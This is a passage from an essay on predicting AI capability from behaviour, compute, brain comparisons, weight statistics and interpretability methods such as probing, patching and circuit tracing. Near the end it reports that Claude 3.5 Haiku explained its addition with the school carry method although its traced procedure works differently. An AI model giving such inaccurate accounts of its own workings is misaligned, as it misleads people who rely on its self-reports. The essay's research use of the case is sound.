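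The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their results varied widely. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself about whether its own examples fitted a concept, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04, but o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the automated test with new questions. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the argument about validity doesn't depend on them.

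As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model's score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts its score on other questions from the same source. Further evidence is needed to predict how well it would do other work, such as advising clients after passing a law exam.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

One way to make that step is to describe tasks by the abilities they require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method has 18 rubrics, each of which grades a question from 0 to 5 or more on one demand. Most of the demands are abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, or fields of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it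 would take a competent person to answer. A further scale records how hard the answer is to guess, so a question with four options scores 75%.

Length is separate because it can make a test harder without requiring more skill. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right will answer only about 60% of questions correctly if each question requires ten correct additions. A tester who saw only the 60% would underestimate that person's arithmetic.

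GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its grades, Zhou and colleagues had five people grade a sample and agree on the levels, and GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand was higher, and defined a model's ability as the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. A test with many more of the hardest questions would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

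Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from how other systems have done on it, so the estimates can change when new systems are added. ADeLe rates difficulty from the wording of the question, so it can place a question on its scales before anyone has tried to answer it, and estimate a model's abilities without reference to other models. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

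Real predictions take more than comparing two lists, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model, using its past results, to estimate its chance of success from a question's demand levels. They tested the program on pairs of questions, one the model had got right and one it had got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the higher chance to the one the model got right. Guessing would score 0.5, as would using the model's average accuracy, which gives every question the same chance.

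The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training entirely, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. Its estimates of the chance of success were off by about two points on new tasks and four on new benchmarks. A language model with eight billion weights, trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79, but its performance fell sharply on new benchmarks.

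This is the strongest evidence so far that behaviour alone can support predictions about new kinds of task. It also partly addresses the worry about a common scale, because the rubrics draw on research into human abilities and the questions rated as more demanding were generally harder for the models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand levels to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model responds.

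With a score of 0.75, the program still puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models, possibly because the collection had too few questions that were hard enough for them. The new benchmarks were also similar to the ones used in training, since both consisted of written questions that researchers had published for general use. None of them was designed to defeat a particular model, as the attacks on KataGo were. The rubrics may also miss causes of failure specific to machines, such as the way a model's software splits a sum into tokens.

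All fifteen systems in the study were language models. To compare them with people, researchers would have to give people the same questions and estimate their abilities in the same way. The resulting profiles might show people ahead on some demands and a model ahead on others. Researchers could then use the profiles and the demands of a job to predict whether a person or the model would do it better, although the predictions about people would need testing too.

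ADeLe's predictions also apply to one model at a time, and each new model has to answer the questions first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an attempt to learn more from questions that have become too easy to separate the best models. A language model reads pairs of transcripts in which two models both answered correctly, and judges which model seems more capable. The method uses these judgments to predict how well the newer model will do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one.

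The method worked better in some periods than in others. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten trials on models from successive half-years. Predictions based on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Few of the earlier transcripts could have shown how much difference the new models' longer reasoning would make.

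## Predicting capability from size, compute and other physical measures

Physical measures are available even for a system that has never been tested, whereas predictions from behaviour require test results from that system or similar ones. Engineers know how many weights their network has and how much computation they used to train it, and scientists can estimate comparable quantities for a brain. If these numbers predicted ability well, researchers could compare a person with an AI system without understanding how either works.

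### Estimating the brain's computing power

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Brains do not work in FLOPs, so researchers ask how many a computer would need to do a brain's work. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of answering. The one he relies on most starts from the pulses that neurons send each other:

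(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 pulses per second) × (1 FLOP per pulse) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The estimate of the firing rate is based partly on the brain's energy supply. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, neurons averaging 1.8 pulses a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The single FLOP stands for a pulse reaching a synapse and raising or lowering the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this change by adding one number to another.

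Carlsmith arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second after allowing for learning and for the process that makes a neuron fire. The main uncertainty is how much biological detail matters. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets about 40 FLOPs per pulse to capture how the effect at the synapse changes over time, and simulating the random behaviour of every molecule might take 10⁴³ FLOP per second. Carlsmith leaves out most of this detail because events inside a cell can affect what a person does only through the signals the cell sends to other cells.

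Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith does not consider this kind of argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough.

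"Enough" here assumes the right software. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks would be enough for a new bridge, but not the minimum number needed or how to build it. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is above the top of his range, but nobody could make it do a person's job.

### Thirty years of learning and one training run

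Carlsmith's figure is for running a brain, while most of the computation behind a language model goes into training it before anyone uses it. Epoch AI therefore estimates the computation in a human upbringing. It assumes 10¹⁴ synapses that each fire between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A person reaches the age of 30 after about a billion seconds, so the total is

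(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) × 10⁹ = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP

The top of this range depends on a firing rate that Carlsmith considers too high. His own range for the whole brain would give a total of 10²² to 10²⁶. The figures for AI models below are outside estimates.

| | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Human upbringing, Epoch AI's range | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Human upbringing, Carlsmith's range | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
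| Training Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

By Epoch AI's figures, training GPT-4 took 2 to 200 times as much computation as a human brain performs during a person's upbringing, and training Grok 4 took 50 to 5,000 times as much.

Counting computation from birth leaves out evolution. Epoch AI defends this by pointing out how little a genome can hold. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte in total, while recording the strength of 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take 100,000 gigabytes. A baby therefore cannot inherit a trained network. It can inherit a layout, a way of learning and some instincts, which may be a large part of why people learn so much from so little data, and the count leaves out the computation evolution needed to produce them. The figure for GPT-4 similarly leaves out the engineers' earlier experiments and the thinking of everyone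 whose writing the model learned from.

Training computation does not determine ability. If it did, GPT-4 would have matched an adult in 2023 and Grok 4 would have been far ahead of one in 2025. Language models were far ahead of people on some tasks, and Epoch AI notes that many can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. But no AI system could do a plumber's work, and even in 2026 the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgment.

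The comparison was more accurate about rough timing. GPT-3, trained with around 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, was among the first programs to write passable prose on almost any subject, and much smaller training runs had produced nothing like it. This is only modest support, because a result can easily fall within a range that spans a factor of a hundred, or ten thousand on Carlsmith's figures.

A single total also cannot show which tasks a system will master. Epoch AI attributes differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. It argues that AI systems now have at least as much computation and data as a person does, and concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks on which people still do better. This reasoning is weak because "algorithms" covers whatever computation and data do not explain, so almost any result would fit.

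Epoch AI uses Moravec's paradox to identify where the brain's algorithms are better. The paradox is the observation that computers find formal reasoning easy and perception and movement hard, while people experience the reverse. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, but very little time to improve algebra. Epoch AI suggests that small differences between people in a skill are one sign that evolution has heavily optimized it. Most adults can pick up a cup about equally well, while the best mathematicians are vastly better at mathematics than the average person. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, programming and digital art early, and the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late.

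Epoch AI calls this picture speculative, but it fits the rise in FrontierMath scores. It fits the research agents less neatly, because they handled the engineering well but failed on judgment, and both are parts of the same job. The forecast is based on evolutionary history and the supply of training data, not on the ratio between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶.

### Birds, planes and 20 watts

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo (2021) uses the history of flight to argue against the view, held by many people, that the brain is too complicated and poorly understood for such comparisons to be worth making. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who predicts that people will build flying machines soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic objects that birds flap their wings, that they can also soar long distances without flapping, and that nobody knows how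 they soar or steer. The sceptic was right about birds, but people built aeroplanes that flew without flapping before anyone fully understood how birds fly.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he looked for data. He then found that the Wright brothers' engine had a ratio close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant collected figures for other engines, which showed that the ratio improved steadily and matched bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are incomplete, and many of the figures for steam engines use the weight of the entire locomotive.

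His more general point is that evolution would have produced a mysterious brain whether or not a simple design could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need far more food and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to find intricate ways of saving space and energy. Engineers can just build a bigger machine. In the language of probability, if M is the fact that the brain is complex and mysterious,

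odds that AI is hard, given M = (odds before considering M) × P(M if AI is hard) / P(M if AI is easy)

If M was almost certain either way, the fraction is close to 1 and M barely changes the odds. To make a good objection, a sceptic has to name a property of the brain, show that AI needs it, and show that engineers will not find it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo thinks someone could make such a case about how little data people need to learn, though he is not convinced by it.

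Kokotajlo's analogy with flight succeeds as a reply to people who cite the brain's mystery as a reason to think that human-level AI is far off. It is much weaker as support for forecasts based on computation. Kokotajlo himself calls the history of flight weak evidence because it is only one case, and he would like to see others in which people tried to build something that nature had already made. Even if people had known that a bird and an aeroplane had equal power for their weight, they could not have predicted from this what each would do better, for example that an early aeroplane could carry a person, which no bird can do, but could not land on a branch.

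Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects comparisons of computation altogether. He points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about how either one uses it.

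He gives two examples of the difference. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a judgment made in half a second can take no more than about a hundred sequential steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can carry out a billion sequential steps in one second. Synapses are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes a brain a lot of computation. A person needs billions of neurons and several seconds to add 16,986 and 11,398, which a chip does in one operation. The computation needed for a task therefore depends on how well the builders understand the task, which a count of synapses doesn't measure.

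The record of forecasts partly supports him. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected human-level AI by about 2010. Computers reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful forecast, drawing on Carlsmith's work. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing how much AI would gain from larger training runs, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Her forecast may turn out to be too late, but nobody can be sure yet.

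Cotra's success with larger training runs also shows that Yudkowsky's objection applies to comparisons between a language model and a brain, but not to comparisons between language models of similar design. Those models use computation in similar ways, and more computation usually gives them better results.

It also helps explain why the optimist about flight was right. A bird and an aeroplane must both hold up their weight against gravity, and the same physical law determines how much power that takes, whatever the shape of the wing. Nobody knows of a similar law that connects computation to good judgment in all possible designs. Memory does have a general limit, because no system can recall more information than it stores. A network whose weights take up 20 kilobytes cannot recite a list of 10,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers, which contains about 41 kilobytes of information. Limits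 like this can be used to predict that a system will fail without knowing how it works, but only on tasks that are far too large for it.

### Brain size and neuron counts

Human brains are built to the same plan, so they should be a favourable case for predicting ability from size. Healthy adults' brains can differ in size by as much as a factor of two. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences*, combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24² ≈ 0.06). If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the larger-brained of two randomly chosen people also has the higher score is

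½ + arcsin(0.24)/π ≈ 0.58

which is only a little better than tossing a coin. An employer would learn far more from a short test.

Size is more informative across species, where it varies much more. MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal had to get food out of a transparent tube by reaching around to the open end instead of grabbing at the food directly. Absolute brain volume best predicted how well a species did. This is at odds with the popular belief, repeated in a 2023 essay on AI in The Intrinsic Perspective, that what matters is brain size relative to body size.

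Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube task to birds of the crow family (*Ravens, New Caledonian Crows and Jackdaws Parallel Great Apes in Motor Self-Regulation Despite Smaller Brains*, 2016). Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh less than a twentieth as much, so a forecast from brain weight would have badly underestimated their performance.

Counting neurons removes part of the discrepancy. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a method of dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei, and she and her colleagues found that birds pack their neurons very tightly. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of its brain that corresponds roughly to a mammal's cortex. A chimpanzee's cortex has perhaps five or six times as many. That is still a large difference for two animals with the same score, though the task may have been too easy to separate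 them.

Neuron counts are also an imperfect predictor of capability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. Its cortex has under 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human cortex. Counting only cortical neurons ranks humans above elephants but below the long-finned pilot whale, which has an estimated 37 billion. Whales may be more intelligent than people suppose, but nobody has found that they outperform humans on a broad range of tasks.

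With AI systems, it is not even clear what to count. The Intrinsic Perspective guessed that GPT-4 had about a trillion weights, a hundredth of the roughly 100 trillion synapses in a human brain. But training GPT-4 took at least twice the computation of a human upbringing, and there is no strong case for preferring either measure. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are not wired like artificial networks at all, so weights and synapses may not be comparable units.

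### Accuracy predicted from a network's weights

Researchers can measure much more in a network than its size, because they can read every weight. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 small image classifiers with 4,970 weights each. All had the same layout, but the researchers varied the training settings and used four image datasets. They summarised each network in 56 numbers, such as the average, spread and largest value of the weights in each layer. They trained a program on half of the networks to estimate accuracy from these numbers, and tested it on the rest.

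The program predicted the networks' accuracy without running any of them on a picture, and its predictions accounted for more than 98% of the variation. Estimates from the training settings alone accounted for 92 to 94%. Many of the networks had learned nothing and were guessing, which made accuracy easier to predict. Part of the program's success came from distinguishing these networks from the rest.

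Unterthiner and colleagues also tested the program on networks unlike those it had learned from. They measured success with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the program ranked correctly minus the share it ranked incorrectly.

| Networks ranked | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout, same pictures | 0.85 to 0.93 | 93 to 97% |
| Same layout, different pictures | 0.60 to 0.80 | 80 to 90% |
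| Larger networks with a different layout | 0.28 to 0.59 | 64 to 80% |

Even the last row is better than chance, so good weights have something in common across different designs. But the program's advantage shrinks quickly as the networks become less familiar. These networks are also tiny by current standards.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, studied large networks that other people had trained and compared two ways of judging a network's quality from its weights. The first uses the overall size of the weights. The second uses a list of values, called eigenvalues, calculated from WᵀW, where W is the table of weights in a layer. The eigenvalues show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. If the weights are random, the eigenvalues stay within a narrow range. In well-trained networks, a few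 are usually much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size u falls off roughly as u^−α. They found that the size of the weights often failed to separate well-trained networks from poorly trained ones, while measures based on α did much better.

These networks are now old, but researchers have recently tested similar measures on newer ones. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a score that needs only the last layer. In its simplest form, it is

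F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(A/G)

where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean, the m-th root of the product of all m values. A lower score should mean a better network. Eigenvalues of 2 and 2 make A and G equal, so the last term is zero. With 1 and 4, A is 2.5 and G is 2, and the last term rises to 0.11.

The score tracked accuracy well among image classifiers, among the Pythia language models and among the Qwen3.5 models. However, Wilson and colleagues derived it for networks that fit their training data perfectly, and they acknowledge that large language models often do not. They also dropped terms that cancel out only when the models being compared were trained on the same data, so the derivation gives no reason to expect the score to rank models from different companies correctly. Within a family of language models, the larger ones are usually better,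 so the number of weights might have given much the same ranking.

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, did compare different families. They calculated α for the layers of 499 open-weight models with 19 million to 70 billion weights. To predict a model's benchmark scores, they found the three models with the most similar pattern of α and averaged their known scores, giving the closest more influence. The predictions were off by an average of about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored from 23 to 71%, and by two to three points on three other tests. A method based on the models' internal activity was more accurate on two of the four tests but took nearly eight times as long to run.

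These are impressive results for a method that never runs the model, but it may work largely by recognising related models. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same pattern to identify which of eight base models 128 others came from, and were right 98% of the time. Many open-weight models are slightly altered copies of a few originals, and they divided the 499 models at random, so a model's close relatives could easily be among those with known scores. The method may therefore not work for a model from an unfamiliar family.

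The pattern also hardly changes in the later phases of training, which makes it a very good indicator of a model's origins. This is a drawback for predicting ability, because those phases can greatly change what a model does. Two descendants of the same base model, one trained further on mathematics and the other on conversation, could look almost identical by this measure but score very differently on a mathematics exam. A stricter test would exclude all of a model's relatives from the data used to predict its scores.

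## What interpretability adds to predictions about an AI system

Measures calculated from a network's weights describe the whole network, but interpretability researchers usually work at a finer scale. They record a network's activations on a particular input, and often change them to see how the answer changes. This could reveal a failure in advance, as the readable rule in the pneumonia model did. How much it reveals depends on the method, because finding a piece of information in a network is much easier than finding out what the network does with it.

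### Four ways of examining a network

A language model given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will probably continue with "Austin". It may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. It may also have a direct link from Dallas to Austin, because the two names often appear together in its training data. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

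A probe is a simple program that tries to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for Texas, a researcher would run the model on sentences about many cities and record the activations h at one layer each time. She would then choose weights w and a constant b so that the formula

P(city is in Texas) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

gives a high value for cities in Texas and a low one for the rest. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. If the probe also works on cities that she left out when choosing the weights, information about the state is present at that layer.

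A model may not use information that a probe can recover from its activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested a language model on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A probe recovered the correct answer from the model's activations about 97% of the time, but the model answered correctly only about 50% of the time. Anyone who used the probe's accuracy to predict the model's score would have greatly overestimated it.

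An ablation tests whether a model uses a part by silencing it, for example by setting its activations to zero, and checking whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version that pushes the activations below zero. When they suppressed the parts that represent Dallas, the model named other state capitals instead of Austin, so its answer depended on those parts. But suppressing the parts that lead the model to name a capital city also stopped it from answering "Austin", although these parts have the same function whichever state is involved. An ablation can therefore show that the model uses a part without showing what the part does.

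Ablation can also miss a part that the model uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the network partly make up for the loss, more on some inputs than on others.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Lindsey and colleagues did something very similar with the Dallas sentence. They ran the model on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the parts that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas parts and activated the California ones while the model processed the Dallas sentence, it answered "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that the model uses this value to determine which state's capital to give, because mere damage could stop it from naming Austin but would be unlikely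 to make it name California's capital.

Patching has weaknesses too. Hu and colleagues point out that its results can vary with how researchers alter the input and how they measure the effect. A transplanted value may also act through a route that the network does not normally use.

Circuit tracing, introduced by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in *Circuit Tracing*, aims to recover the whole sequence of steps from question to answer. The main obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the original's layers of neurons using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. The second network for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable idea, such as Texas.

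The researchers then run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They discard the small contributions, label each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it, and draw the result as a diagram with arrows. For the Dallas prompt, the diagram contained both the two-step route through Texas and a direct shortcut.

Such a diagram is at first only a hypothesis about how the model computes its answer, because it describes the imitation. The researchers have to test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as they did with Texas and California.

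### Predicting which answers are right

If researchers know how a model gets familiar questions right, they can check whether it handles an unfamiliar question the same way. If it does, its answer is more likely to be right. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

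In one task, the model is given a sentence about two people, in which one name appears twice, and must produce the other name. In a second, it must determine whether an item's price falls within a range. The third is to name the country a city is in, after seeing an example with a different city, and the fourth is to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the last task, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books and is then shown a passage from one of them. It succeeds if it does not identify the book.

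Researchers had previously worked out the main steps for the tasks involving names and prices, but only part of the mechanism for the other tasks. With multiple-choice questions, for example, they knew something about how a model picks a position in the list of options, but not how it answers a question about algebra or international law.

Huang and colleagues then changed details that should make no difference. They used Chinese names, replaced the dollar sign with another currency's, added typing errors, or relabelled options A to D as Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. The model's accuracy fell, for example from 96% to 80% on price questions with typing errors. The researchers wanted to predict which of the model's answers were wrong.

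A typical price question asks whether an item costs between $3 and $8 and gives its price as $5. The known procedure makes two checks and answers "yes" only if the item passes both:

P: is the price above the lower limit?
Q: is the price below the upper limit?

Nothing inside the network is labelled P or Q, so a search program has to find where the model stores each result. It takes pairs of questions that the model answered correctly, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and adjusts which part it copies until the answers change as the procedure says they should. The part is usually a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations. If r is a list of weights scaled to length 1, the copying step is

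h_new = h_old + r × (r·h_source − r·h_old)

The product r·h measures how far the activations lie along the direction. The step sets this product to its value in the other run and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

Huang and colleagues call their main method counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model is asked whether a £12 item costs between £4 and £9 and answers "no". Under the known procedure, the item should have failed the upper-limit check. The tester takes an earlier dollar question, which the model correctly answered "yes", and replaces its upper-limit result with the one from the pound question. If the answer changes to "no", the check on the pound question did produce a clear "too expensive", and the model's answer to that question is probably right. If the answer stays "yes", the "no" to the pound question probably came from something other than that check and deserves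 less trust.

The tester repeats this with several familiar questions, and the score for the new answer is the share of those questions whose answers change or stay the same as expected. She does not need to know the right answer to the pound question.

Researchers judge such scores by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Zhou and colleagues used for ADeLe. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

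Counterfactual simulation had no clear advantage on familiar questions. On prices, it scored 0.907, compared with 0.955 for an ordinary probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the question. But when the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. The probe had apparently relied on information that correlated with correct answers in dollar questions but did not help produce them.

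The table gives one altered version of each task. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own words, calculated by whichever of four methods performed best.

| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, now Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Prices, in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Countries, with examples only from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
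| Multiple choice, with a misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, with the question reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC across the altered tasks by 13.84% over earlier methods, and was the best method on eight of the ten. The reworded Harry Potter question was among its weakest results, with a score of 0.772, only slightly better than the confidence method. The gains were largest on names and prices, where researchers knew the mechanism best, as one would expect if knowing the mechanism helps.

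The country task gave similar results. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and confidence scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. Counterfactual simulation was therefore most useful where the model made the most mistakes.

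These questions are only mildly out of distribution. Huang and colleagues deliberately kept the task the same and changed its surface details, and switching a price range from dollars to pounds is a much smaller change than going from a law exam to a legal career. Their method also has to run the model on each new question, because it needs the activations and the answer. It therefore estimates whether an existing answer is right, whereas someone choosing a system often wants to know how it will do on questions it hasn't been asked yet. The method could still help where new questions are easy to collect but their answers take a lot of work to check.

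### The same approach with computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the approach on harder material. They had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge with a "yes" or "no" whether each program was correct. The models judged poorly, with an accuracy between 57% and 74% when averaged over correct and incorrect programs, where guessing would give 50%. Campos and colleagues therefore tried to predict which verdicts were right.

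Researchers used patching to find six directions that controlled the verdict, and trained a probe on only those directions. When they trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on programs in another, it averaged 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.67 for a probe on all the activations and 0.64 for the model's confidence. Probes on six random directions did much worse, so the advantage did not come just from using fewer numbers. But for gpt-oss, no method based on patching was significantly better than the best other method.

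Predicting results on a different benchmark was harder still. Campos and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Coder predictors on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use existing software libraries. All of them fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.55. With the benchmarks swapped, the patching methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly better than confidence at 0.67.

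Their results for gpt-oss also show that being able to control an answer does not mean being able to predict whether it is right. At some layers, transplanting the six directions produced the intended verdict in 91 to 95% of tests, but a probe on those directions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 when the programming language changed. The researchers had found where the model stores its verdict, but a model can store a wrong verdict as firmly as a right one, so reading the verdict clearly does not guarantee a good prediction of whether it is correct.

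*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) tests the related idea that right answers should survive larger disturbances to a model's activations than wrong ones. On average they did, but the resulting score only weakly predicted whether an individual answer was right, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.62 in one test of Qwen2.5-7B.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

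Addition is a good case for comparing a model's procedure with a human one, because schools teach an explicit method. To add 36 and 59, a child first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. She then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the same total without writing out any working. They found two main paths that operate at the same time. One estimates the sum as near 92 by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60. The other works out only the last digit. In this path, a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Later features combine the two results to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

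The path for last digits works like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but nothing in the traced procedure corresponds to carrying a one.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic by a separate process. Anyone who used this description to predict the model's mistakes would therefore be relying on the wrong procedure.

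The researchers tested the account in an unusual setting, citations of the journal Polymer. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active there, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The model apparently uses the same addition feature to work out the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18.

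This is evidence that one part of the procedure also operates in contexts very different from written sums. It also supports the prediction that damaging this feature would cause mistakes in journal dates as well as in arithmetic. The test did not measure which sums the undamaged model gets wrong, but the two procedures would probably produce different patterns of mistakes.

| What goes wrong | Procedure | Answer to 36 + 59 | Expected pattern |
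|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten carry | School method | 85 | Ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry |
| A rough estimate more than five away from the true sum | Parallel paths | 85 or 105 | Ten too low or too high, with or without a carry |
| A wrong fact, such as 6 + 9 = 14 | Either | 94 | Wrong last digit on sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9 |

The patterns in the table are inferences from the descriptions, and those for parallel paths assume that the model picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. Lindsey and colleagues did not test these patterns on the model or on people. To test them, a researcher could collect wrong answers to sums that need no carry, such as 42 + 57. Answers of 89 or 109 would fit the parallel paths and be hard to explain by a forgotten carry.

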